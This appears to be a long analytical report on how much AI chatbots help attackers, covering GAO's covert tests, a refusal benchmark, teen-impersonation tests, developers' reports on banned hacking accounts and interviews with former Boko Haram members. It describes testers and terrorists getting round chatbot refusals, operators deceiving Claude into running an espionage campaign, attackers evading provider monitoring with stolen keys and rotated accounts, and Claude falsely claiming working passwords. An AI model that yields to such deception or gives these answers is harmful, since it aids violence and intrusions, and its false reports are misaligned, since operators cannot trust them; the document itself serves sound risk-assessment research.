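The easiest approach would be to add a third score to a planning trial. Experienced investigators could read each plan, mark where they would expect somebody to notice, and estimate the chance that it would stay secret. RAND's judges already included someone who worked for a campus police department, and Mouton and colleagues suggest dividing their two broad ratings into narrower ones. A written plan still wouldn't show whether people would follow the advice, or what evidence their use of AI would leave.

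A simulated plot could test both. Participants might try to organise something harmless in secret, such as an event in a fictional town with invented shops, neighbours and messages. Investigators would try to identify the plotters from tips and records. Most players would need innocent goals, because the task would be too easy if investigators knew that everyone was plotting. The researchers would also have to count false accusations, because investigators could catch every plotter by accusing everyone.

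To measure the net security effect, the researchers could randomly assign plotters to work without AI, with a private AI system, or with one whose simulated provider could report them. In an invented example, 40% of the first group stay undiscovered, compared with 50% of the second and 35% of the third. The advice then raises the share who stay undiscovered by 10 percentage points and the monitoring lowers it by 15, so the net effect of the monitored system is a 5-point reduction. The researchers could also estimate λ from the time before each discovery.

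Such a trial would need about 390 plotters in each group to detect a difference between 40% and 50% with 80% power, or about 640 with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Every trial discussed here had fewer than 200 participants in total. A smaller study could detect only large effects, although it might still show which clues investigators relied on.

The main danger is that the study would record which ways of hiding are effective. Researchers could limit this danger by using detection rules that exist only in the game, restricting access to the transcripts, and publishing success rates without describing the methods. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI institutes register sensitive trials securely and review their methods before any data collection. They also recommend safe substitute tasks, because there are ethical limits on trials that could cause real harm.

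Safer substitutes, however, may reveal less about real plots. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing a substitute by checking whether its results predict results on similar tasks, and suggest that it should explain more than 25% of the variation in new data. Researchers cannot run that check against real attacks, but they could check whether the game reproduces known patterns, such as Jensen and colleagues' finding that plotters who try to recruit others succeed less often. If recruiting did not reduce the chance of success in the game, its estimate of how much AI helps by replacing accomplices would be unreliable.

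Hacking is easier to test, because researchers can build an isolated network and let people attack it without harming anyone. Sperisen and colleagues call for evaluations with active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They warn that these would be complex and expensive, and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Researchers could randomly give AI to some attackers and some defenders, then record how long each intrusion went undetected. This would not show whether the police could later identify the attacker.

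## Tests of what chatbots will tell a would-be attacker

Controlled trials are slow and expensive, so much of the public evidence on chatbots and attack planning comes from testers who pose as attackers, ask a chatbot for help and record its answers. These tests cover operational and security advice, which the trials have mostly neglected. But nobody attempts the same task without AI, so the tests can't show uplift, though their results are easily mistaken for it.

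### How GAO ran its covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan requested GAO's *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, which is dated 16 October 2026 and was released on 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose four popular American chatbots. They randomly assigned two to tests involving a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and two to tests involving an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The companies did not know about the tests. GAO did not publish its prompts or say which chatbot produced which results.

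All four chatbots refused at first. The investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, though GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

MeriTalk reports that investigators assembled the plans themselves from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They checked what they could through research, site visits and expert advice. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive would detonate, GAO director Kevin Walsh says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Other experts confirmed that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

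GAO called the plans "largely viable" based on only one test of each chatbot. It changed some checks for safety reasons, did not test every instruction, and did not assess whether a real attack would succeed.

### Technical, operational and security help in the results

News accounts describe all three kinds of help.

| Kind of help | What the chatbots supplied | Checks and errors in the news accounts |
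|---|---|---|
| Technical | Instructions for an explosive device and information on damaging the grid | Experts confirmed that both would work to some extent |
| Operational | Locations from all four chatbots, timing from three, and help with transport and supplies | One date did not match a scheduled event, some maps were wrong, and some answers overlooked physical barriers |
| Security | Advice on avoiding the police, from both chatbots in the explosives scenario, and an escape route | None |

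The reported errors are mostly operational. Walsh told Cybernews that the two chatbots in the explosives scenario were "free of hallucinations", while those in the grid scenario had some problems. But IBTimes UK reports that one plan gave the wrong date, and only the explosives plans seem to have included exact dates, so Walsh may have been referring to the instructions for the device. If so, one plan combined sound technical help with faulty operational help, a difference hidden by the single verdict of "largely viable". A plotter could easily correct the date by checking it, but might otherwise arrive on the wrong day.

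The evidence on help with avoiding detection is the weakest. Homeland Security Newswire's description of the advice on avoiding the police comes from other reporting. Judging whether a buyer would attract attention also takes someone who investigates plots, since a bomb squad commander's expertise is in judging devices.

GAO also recorded how the companies reacted, which gives a little evidence about how much using AI exposes an attacker. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, which does little good if the user has already copied the answers, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

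Walsh told FedScoop that GAO had discussed more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. If that company did not close the account during the test, the chance that any one prompt would lead to a closure was probably below 1%, because at 1% an account would stay open through 300 prompts only about 5% of the time. This rough estimate treats all the prompts as equally suspicious, although many were harmless, and it doesn't cover the risk of being reported to the police.

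### Anthropic's objection: no baseline

Anthropic complained that GAO had no comparison with ordinary search. GAO has a rough measure of what people achieved with a chatbot (HAI), but none of what they would have achieved without one (H, the denominator of the uplift formula). GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful.

The tests can't support a claim that the chatbots made an attack easier or quicker to plan, because nobody in them did the same work without a chatbot. They therefore don't support Cybernews's statement that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months. GAO could have added a control group with the same scenarios, the same 12 hours and a search engine.

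GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few tests for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons among chatbots. A second attempt with the same chatbot might have taken much longer or failed. Still, the safeguards failed in the tests GAO ran, and experts considered the resulting information usable.

### OpenAI's objection: who supplied what

OpenAI argued that GAO did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO referred OpenAI to further details in its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

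That reply defends a narrower claim than the report's subtitle suggests. A chatbot can provide useful information without making a plan viable. Hassan went further still, saying that a terrorist could "walk away with a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. A real terrorist might not have the investigators' experience, and nobody knows how good the plans would have been without that experience.

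HAI is supposed to measure a person and a model together, and real attackers also add what they know, so combining human and AI contributions can be reasonable. But the person has to resemble the attacker in the threat model. Experienced investigators might have written a similar plan without a chatbot, in which case H would be high and U close to 1. A novice would have a lower H, but might also have got less out of the chatbot.

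GAO could partly settle the matter with the transcripts it already has. Someone could mark where each detail in a plan came from, and experts could then score the plan with the chatbot's details removed. The drop in the score would show how much the plan relied on the chatbot. That drop would overstate uplift if the investigators could have found the same details elsewhere.

Even if both objections are correct, GAO's tests still show that skilled and persistent people could get usable attack information from four popular chatbots in spring 2026. This finding about safeguards matters because all four companies rely on them.

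### Many refusals and a few harmful answers

One company told GAO that about a third of the answers to GAO's roughly 300 prompts were harmless, another third were refusals, and others steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh responded in his FedScoop interview that GAO still "got the nefarious information that we were after". Even a chatbot with a high refusal rate can help an attacker if its remaining answers contain enough information.

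OpenAI said that it had reviewed 325 responses and that three responses had fallen short of its policies. If the three were among the 325, they made up less than 1%. The investigators may have needed only a few bad answers, or much of the plan may have come from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable or from the investigators themselves. Acceptable answers could plausibly have provided operational help, because a question about a building or an event can look innocent until someone combines the answer with others.

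All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. In Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT. OpenAI put the same requests to its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which refused the requests behind the three faulty responses and generally gave safer answers. GAO did not verify this result. Repeating old requests is also an easier test than the original, because investigators would have tried something else if the new model had refused.

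SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates users differently and that GAO's paid American accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. GAO's result for Grok may therefore not apply to every user, although a subscription is a small obstacle for someone planning an attack. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Publishing that detail could help attackers, but GAO could give it to the companies privately.

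### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

GAO studied four chatbots closely. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit based in London, tested many more models but put much less effort into each. It announced the results in July in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). Its director, Hadley, gives a fuller account in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026).

The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They asked each question in English, with no follow-up and no attempt to defeat the safeguards. The questions covered 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had identified. The testers worded each request in three ways, stating a harmful purpose, a harmless purpose or no purpose.

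Models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began with a refusal or warning and then gave the content anyway. About a third of all responses gave what Tech Against Terrorism calls "usable uplift", meaning real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Roughly a quarter of the 43% of responses that were not full refusals gave no such help.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was openly harmful and 42% of the same requests when it was harmless. Information is equally useful to an attacker whatever reason he gives, so this difference reflects the models' willingness to answer. An attacker has reason to lie about his purpose, so the higher figure is more relevant to him.

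Two of the 27 models were copies from which third parties had removed the safety training. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Hadley included them as a worst case. If each model gave the same number of responses and every compliant answer from these two counted as usable uplift, leaving them out would reduce the overall figure from 33% to about 28%. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest.

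### How the benchmark judged "beyond a web search"

Hadley explains that, for each request, the organisation had an AI agent search the web for what a competent person could have found in public sources in a similar time. Graders then compared the results with the model's answer. For requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, the testers also considered accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer in this area that went beyond public sources, and nine gave technically accurate and usable content.

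This method provides a baseline, which GAO's tests lacked. But it compares only information, and no one tried to use either set of results. Someone could get an answer that no search would return and still not write a better plan. The benchmark therefore measures something that might contribute to U in the formula, rather than U itself.

A poor search for the baseline also makes a model look more helpful than it is. The benchmark does not compare operational advice with what an experienced accomplice could offer.

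Hadley says that every figure in the pilot is a lower bound, because a real user could persist after a refusal. That is reasonable as a claim about how often models will help someone. But it doesn't follow that the figures understate the risk, because the average weights rarely used and popular models equally, and the pilot doesn't require an attacker to act on the answers.

### Results by category

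Tech Against Terrorism has published approximate results for some categories.

| Subject of the request | Result | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Models refused about 80% of requests | Technical |
| Edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms | Models refused about a third | Mostly technical |
| Operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations | Models complied with about two-thirds | Mostly security and operational |

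Hadley concludes that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. The figures fit both that explanation and the narrow thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. But the weak results for edged weapons and improvised chemical weapons show that the gap isn't simply between technical help and advice on operations or attacker security. Models seem to refuse most reliably when a subject is widely recognised as dangerous.

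Models may answer questions about operational security freely because the answers add little. Much of the advice is public, and journalists and people hiding from violent partners ask similar questions. A high compliance rate for these questions therefore doesn't mean that models give the most uplift on them. To show which category gives the most uplift, Tech Against Terrorism would need to publish the share of answers in each category that went beyond a web search.

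The category figures may also rest on few questions. The press release refers to almost 2,500 prompts, but Hadley's figure counts responses from all 27 models, or about 93 per model. If every model received each request in all three versions, there were about 31 different requests, slightly more than one for each of the 26 kinds of misuse. A few unusually easy or hard requests could noticeably change a category's result.

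Tech Against Terrorism has an interest in the findings because it offers to help developers build its list of misuses into their testing. It paid for the benchmark with its own money, so no developer influenced the work through funding.

### Chatbots and simulated teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with the broadcaster CNN to have testers pose as teenagers planning violence. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that eight of ten popular chatbots gave actionable help across hundreds of tests, which began in November 2025.

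In a passage that ASIS International quotes, CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that most of the chatbots gave guidance on weapons, tactics and choosing a target. This guidance includes both technical and operational help. Some of it was probably easy to find elsewhere. For example, NDTV's *Major AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan School Shootings, Bombings* reports that ChatGPT provided school maps, which a pupil at the school would have little need for.

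Ahmed argued that such requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal". This is a judgement about how a chatbot should treat a child who talks about violence, and it holds even if the child could have found the same facts with a search engine. Ahmed also wrote that a user can move "within minutes" from a vague impulse to a detailed plan. The tests can show that a chatbot will supply the details that quickly, but not whether a real teenager would become more likely to act, because the testers had no violent impulse.

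CCDH's result can't be ranked against the others because it counts chatbots that gave actionable help, while Tech Against Terrorism counts individual responses and GAO counts chatbots that eventually complied with skilled investigators. A chatbot could refuse nearly every request in the July benchmark and still fail GAO's test.

### Why a harmful answer is not uplift

A harmful answer gives an attacker uplift only if it helps him do more than he could have done without it. It may repeat something he already knows or could easily look up, or it may be wrong, which could make his attack less likely to succeed. Even a correct answer that he couldn't easily have found elsewhere may be useless to him if he lacks the skill, money or nerve to act on it.

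A model that answers more harmful requests may still provide less uplift. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests, but only five answers contain anything useful that the user could not have found elsewhere. A second answers only 20, but 15 of those answers do. Hadley recommends measuring willingness and uplift separately because the remedies differ. A developer can reduce willingness with better safeguards, but if the few answers that still get through are very dangerous, it may have to limit the model's knowledge or restrict access to it.

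Hadley also objects to looking for uplift in a single decisive answer. He argues that small corrections and encouragement can accumulate over a long conversation, especially for someone radicalising alone. This could raise both the quality of a plan and the number of people who attempt one. The argument is plausible, but a benchmark with one question per conversation can't test it. A trial would have to compare people who had long conversations with a chatbot to people who spent the same time searching.

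A risk estimate should still account for how often a model refuses to help, because an attacker can't benefit from help he doesn't get. Some controlled trials measure how much a model could help with its safeguards off, and refusal tests can show how likely a user is to get that help with them on. Suppose a trial finds that a model without safeguards raises the chance that an attacker's weapon works from 10% to 20%. If he has a 30% chance of getting that help with safeguards on, the overall chance that his weapon works is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%, or 13%.

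That 30% has to apply to an attacker who keeps trying, not to a single request. If a model refuses 80% of requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer. Attempts are not independent in practice, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. But the calculation shows how a high refusal rate on single questions is compatible with GAO's results.

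Refusals can also make an attacker easier to catch. Under the same assumption, he would need an average of five attempts to get an answer from a model that refuses 80% of requests, but only one and a half from a model that refuses a third. Each extra attempt gives the provider another chance to notice him, if it reviews refused requests and acts on them. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, refusals only slow him down.

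## What AI developers see in accounts they ban

Testers who pose as attackers can find out what a chatbot will tell them, but real attackers may want something else. AI developers can see what attackers ask for when they investigate accounts that seem to break their rules, and they sometimes publish what they find. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Most of these cases concern hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda rather than physical attacks. The published reports are good evidence of how attackers use AI, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps them.

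### How Anthropic chose and scored 832 accounts

The largest study of this kind is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The study leaves out banned accounts with too little detail to classify what the user did, so it probably underrepresents people who revealed little or whom Anthropic stopped early.

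Anthropic summarised the activity in each account and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that the SaferAI team also used. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 "tactics", which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. They then gave each account a three-part risk score from 0 to 100.

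| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, other intelligence about the user, and the user's efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to help with the request, and access through tools that can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm from AI's part in the operation |

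Guru and colleagues add these parts together, whereas the formula for expected harm multiplies its terms. They chose addition because a product is zero if any part is zero, and they want investigators to notice, for example, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim yet. They acknowledge that the scores therefore don't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account that scores 60 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30, and neither score can be used as a value for c, e or s.

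The score also combines what the attacker does on his own with the help the model gives him. Suppose two users get identical help with the same malware, but one takes more care to hide from Anthropic. His precautions earn him more points for threat, so his total is higher even though Claude gave him no more help. An assessor who took the higher score as a sign of help with operational security would be attributing the attacker's own precautions to the model.

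### What the attackers wanted

Of the 832 accounts, 84.4% used Claude for what ATT&CK calls "defense evasion", the most common tactic in the data. The most common techniques within that tactic hide malicious code or disable the software that looks for it, so the figure doesn't mean that most attackers wanted help avoiding the police. The table shows some of the main uses, and one account can appear in several rows.

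| Use of Claude | Share of accounts | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% | Technical |
| Disguising malicious code | 65% | Technical |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% | Technical |
| Disabling or getting round security software | 55% | Technical |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30% | Technical |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% | Technical, often with operational decisions |

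The study doesn't estimate how many users wanted advice on protecting their own identities. Some such help may fall under other headings. For example, Guru and colleagues include code that makes a browser harder for websites to recognise under "developing capabilities", although such code can help hide a person's identity.

OpenAI (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who wanted ChatGPT to help with features that would stop security software from detecting their malware. The operator also tried to hide their own activity. They used several accounts and connected through proxy servers, which conceal where internet traffic comes from.

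Hiding code can still affect an attacker's security. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt any that was recognised. Each rebuild is technical help, but together the rebuilds could raise s by keeping a campaign running longer before anyone stops it.

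Using ATT&CK also limited how much operational help the researchers could find. It lists individual techniques and has no entries for an AI system that decides what to do next or coordinates a whole attack. Guru and colleagues think this behaviour sets the most dangerous users apart, and are discussing with MITRE how to add it. Until MITRE does, counts based on ATT&CK will tend to make AI's help look more technical than it is.

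### Which accounts scored highest

Guru and colleagues compared each user's technical skill with the rest of the user's score and found a correlation of 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. They conclude that skill is a weak guide to how much uplift someone gets from AI. However, the rest of the score also includes the user's intent and efforts to avoid detection, so it isn't a measure of uplift.

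The measure of skill is also uncertain, because Claude graded it from the users' prompts and tools. An expert who gives Claude only routine work may look like a beginner, and such errors would weaken the correlation. The result still supports the more modest conclusion that a developer shouldn't assume an account is low-risk because its owner seems unskilled.

What people did with Claude was more informative. The 54 users who used it to move between machines inside a network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The highest-scoring users also relied on it more for stealing passwords and exploring networks they had already broken into. Hiding code and preparing tools were about equally common among low and high scorers.

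Part of this pattern may come from the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues say that movement within networks carries one of the highest risk weights. But the pattern also makes sense because someone inside a live network has to respond to what they find there, which takes operational judgement as well as working code.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Help with developing capabilities such as malware became 12% less common, while help with finding user accounts inside a compromised system became 8.9% more common. Guru and colleagues believe that attackers with low or moderate skill increasingly used Claude during live operations. They acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the rise.

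For better detection alone to explain the whole rise in the share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher, Anthropic would have to become about two and a half times better at catching these riskier users, relative to the others, whatever the starting numbers. Suppose 1,000 attackers use Claude in each half of the year, and 400 of them are medium risk or higher both times. If Anthropic catches 40% of the low-risk attackers throughout, but goes from catching 30% of the riskier ones to 77%, the riskier group's share of banned accounts rises from 33% to 56% without any change in the attackers.

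That is a large improvement for six months, so detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But Anthropic expanded its detection of hacking after discovering a major espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, near the start of the second half of the study. Claude also became more capable during the year. Because the model's ability to help counts towards the score, the same request could have scored higher later on. That would be a real increase in risk, but it wouldn't mean that the attackers had changed. A rising share of banned accounts also can't show that the number of attackers is growing.

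### When the model carries out the attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the September campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. It reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* attributes the campaign more cautiously to a group with a "likely China nexus".

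The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and connected it to hacking tools it could run itself. Claude then searched for weaknesses, exploited them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided which data to take.

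*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* contrasts this campaign with one from earlier in 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. People were much more involved in directing the earlier operation, and the paper treats the change as a turning point from AI that assists attackers to AI that acts for them. Two cases are weak evidence of a turning point. But Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it describes, although it chose those cases because they were notable or new.

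An assessor can classify a chatbot's advice one answer at a time. Classifying individual actions is harder when a model decides what to try next and then does it, because a single action can involve both technical and operational help. The assessor can instead classify the jobs the model takes over. In GTG-1002, the technical work was finding and exploiting a software flaw, and the operational work was choosing which lead to follow, keeping track of several targets over many days and writing up the results for other operators.

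Much of the group's gain was probably operational. The group relied mainly on freely available hacking tools and put its own development effort into connecting them to Claude. It used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users, but got the maximum score of 100. A state-sponsored group could presumably have used the same tools without AI, but would have needed more people to attack so many organisations at once. A test of whether Claude can exploit a particular flaw would miss most of that benefit, which may appear in the formula as more attempts (N) rather than a higher c.

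Still, nobody can say how much of the gain came from operational help, because the operational and technical help depended on each other. Claude's coordination would have achieved little if Claude had been unable to carry out the technical steps. Researchers could use an isolated test network to have people make the decisions while a model does the technical work, then reverse the roles and compare the results.

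The 80–90% figure also measures how much of the work Claude did, not how important that work was. People still made the most important decisions. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic's September report describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes" and says that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Assessors therefore shouldn't assume that a more autonomous attack is more harmful.

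Using Claude also exposed GTG-1002, because the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic would not have seen the activity if people had run the same tools without Claude. The victims might have discovered the intrusions anyway, so the campaign doesn't show whether the net security effect of using Claude was positive or negative.

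### How well the attackers protected themselves

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some operators took precautions and then gave themselves away. For example, Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. But they repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and jobs. A French-speaking criminal with suspected links to the ShinyHunters hacking group left details of his own servers inside a victim's system.

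OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes something similar in two Chinese propaganda operations. Both groups used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. One had it write and edit internal work reports, which showed OpenAI how the group tried to avoid detection on social media, including by keeping backup accounts. ChatGPT may have improved the group's plans for secrecy, or only the wording of the reports.

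These operators hid their locations but treated the chatbot like a colleague. Anthropic's September report also describes attackers who made themselves harder to trace. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, so losing one account would have barely disrupted his work.

Other attackers used stolen API keys, codes that give a program access to an AI model and charge the use to the key's owner. Anthropic points out that the activity then appears to come from the owner. A French-speaking political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. If a provider blocks a stolen key after detecting misuse, the attacker loses access but may remain anonymous. An assessor should therefore estimate separately how likely monitoring is to identify an attacker and how likely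 it is to interrupt him.

Selling anonymous access also appears to have become a business. Google Cloud reports that attackers now seek anonymous, premium access to AI models through professional services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that AI was making attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, the group was describing use on an "industrial scale". If anonymous access is spreading along with heavier use, an estimate of λ based on attackers who sign up under their own names will be too high for many other attackers.

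OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers can also divide their work among several models, so that no one company sees all of it. OpenAI's June report says that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own systems. OpenAI may learn of that use only if the operators also use ChatGPT.

### What banned accounts leave out

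Developers' reports lack the control groups that Aguirre and colleagues used in their hacking trial. Anthropic's September report defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of attacks. But Anthropic's investigators saw only attacks that used AI. They report that the political hacker with stolen keys targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14, and they believe campaigns like his would have needed a team a year earlier. They may be right, but to calculate U they would need to know how many organisations he could have broken into with ordinary tools.

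The trade in stolen access is indirect evidence that AI helps criminals, since they are unlikely to keep paying for something useless. It doesn't show how much AI helps, or whether criminals value it for technical work, planning or something else. Someone may also use Claude to save an hour on a task he could already do.

Studying only detected accounts can also make attackers look more careless than they are. Suppose half of all attackers are careless, and a developer catches 60% of them but only 10% of the careful ones. About 86% of the attackers it catches will then be careless. Stories about operators who reveal their employers to a chatbot therefore show that such mistakes happen, but not how common they are.

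Anthropic used automated safeguards to help find the accounts, Claude to grade technical skill, and automated safety classifiers for part of the impact score. If these systems overlook a certain kind of misuse, some of the accounts involved may never enter the study, and others may receive scores that are too low. Outside experts could check for low scores by scoring a sample of accounts without seeing Anthropic's scores. To check for missing accounts, they would need to examine accounts that Anthropic hasn't banned, which would raise privacy concerns.

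Developers could make their data more useful for estimating attacker security by publishing how long each account was active before they banned it, and whether anyone identified its owner. Assessors could then estimate how long monitoring takes to detect the attackers it catches. They would still have to allow for those it never catches, perhaps by using police investigations that uncovered a person's AI use by other means.

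## Interviews and court cases about attackers who used AI

AI developers can see what a banned user asked for, but they rarely learn what the user did with the answers. Interviews with former attackers and records of criminal cases can sometimes link an attacker's requests to what he did afterward. These sources cover far fewer people than Anthropic's study of banned accounts, but most of those people planned physical violence, which Anthropic's study leaves out.

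### Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members

The most detailed study is Antonia Juelich's *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. The interviewees came from both of the group's factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and its rival, JAS. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Juelich says people rarely want to talk about this subject and that she gained access by working on the group for almost a decade and doing a lot to build trust.

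She carried out the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, as she explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. Former members dated the group's first use of AI to 2023, and according to a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, the methods they described were generally those used up to the end of 2024. The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

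Their accounts include all three kinds of help.

| Kind of help | Uses that former members described |
|---|---|
| Technical | Identifying and operating captured weapons, fixing faults, making explosive devices more powerful, arming drones |
| Operational | Deciding how many fighters to send, getting past defences, logistics, changing tactics during an attack, reviewing failures |
| Security | Monitoring the group's own camps and improving operational security more generally |

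One former fighter said that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60. "With the help of AI", he said, the group learned that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. This is operational guidance, but it is unclear how much the AI system added, because losing 60 fighters would lead most commanders to consider smaller units. The AI system may have suggested the idea, confirmed it or only helped with the details, and the uplift would differ in each case.

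Another story shows the limits of advice. ISWAP fighters on motorcycles failed to take a military base because they couldn't cross the trench around it. A former commander said the fighters had seen motorcycles make similar jumps in a film and asked AI how to do it. Mechanics then modified the motorcycles and the riders practised. The Decoder reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

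The advice on modifying the motorcycles was technical, while working out how to get past the trench was operational. The riders still had to do the dangerous practice themselves, which fits Kenney's argument that practical know-how comes from experience. The idea came from a film, not a chatbot, and many harmless sources explain motorcycle jumping. The group might therefore have managed the same attack without AI, perhaps more slowly or with more deaths.

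### How the study treats uplift

As Premium Times explains, Juelich documents former Boko Haram members' belief that AI made them more effective. She does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

Juelich's idea of uplift is broader than most developers' thresholds. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, it includes faster, larger and more precise attacks and better operational security. She also argues that several improvements together can enable complex operations that no single improvement would, which is the same reasoning as for multiplying c, e and s in the risk formula. Since she doesn't claim that AI made new attacks possible, her argument is best read as explaining how gains can combine rather than as evidence that they did.

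In her later article, Juelich applies this reasoning to small gains. She accepts that some uses look harmless in isolation, such as learning to jump a motorcycle, and that none of the cases has reached the scale of a mass-casualty catastrophe. But former members said AI was important in teaching them to arm drones, which she cites as an example of small gains adding up to a new capability. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that AI was a "force multiplier" and less likely to produce new types of attack. This is close to CSIS's expectation of gradual change, although even a small improvement can lead to many deaths when an armed group attacks often.

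### Training and dedicated AI units

Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and taught commanders how to word prompts and get round refusals. Former JAS members said different jihadist contacts had trained them.

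Both factions then set up teams to use AI on behalf of everyone else. ASIS International says the teams had between five and 20 people. Dnews' *Απλώς ρώτα το Grok*, a Greek report that draws on Al Jazeera, quotes a former JAS commander who described a unit of 23 people in a solar-powered workplace. The members included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions up to commanders or the AI unit, who sent back answers.

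These units differ from the attackers in most tests. Hong and colleagues studied novices in a laboratory, and Tech Against Terrorism sent each question in its benchmark once. In Boko Haram, a trained user could try several chatbots, ask a trainer for help after a refusal, and show the answer to a specialist who might notice a mistake. Such a group may gain less technical knowledge than a novice would, because it already has experts, but it is better able to act on what it learns.

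Juelich therefore wants developers to test safeguards against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep trying. A developer could let a team of testers work together for weeks, with access to several companies' models. This would show how well safeguards work against an organised group, but developers would still need a comparison team without AI to measure uplift.

### How the group handled its own exposure

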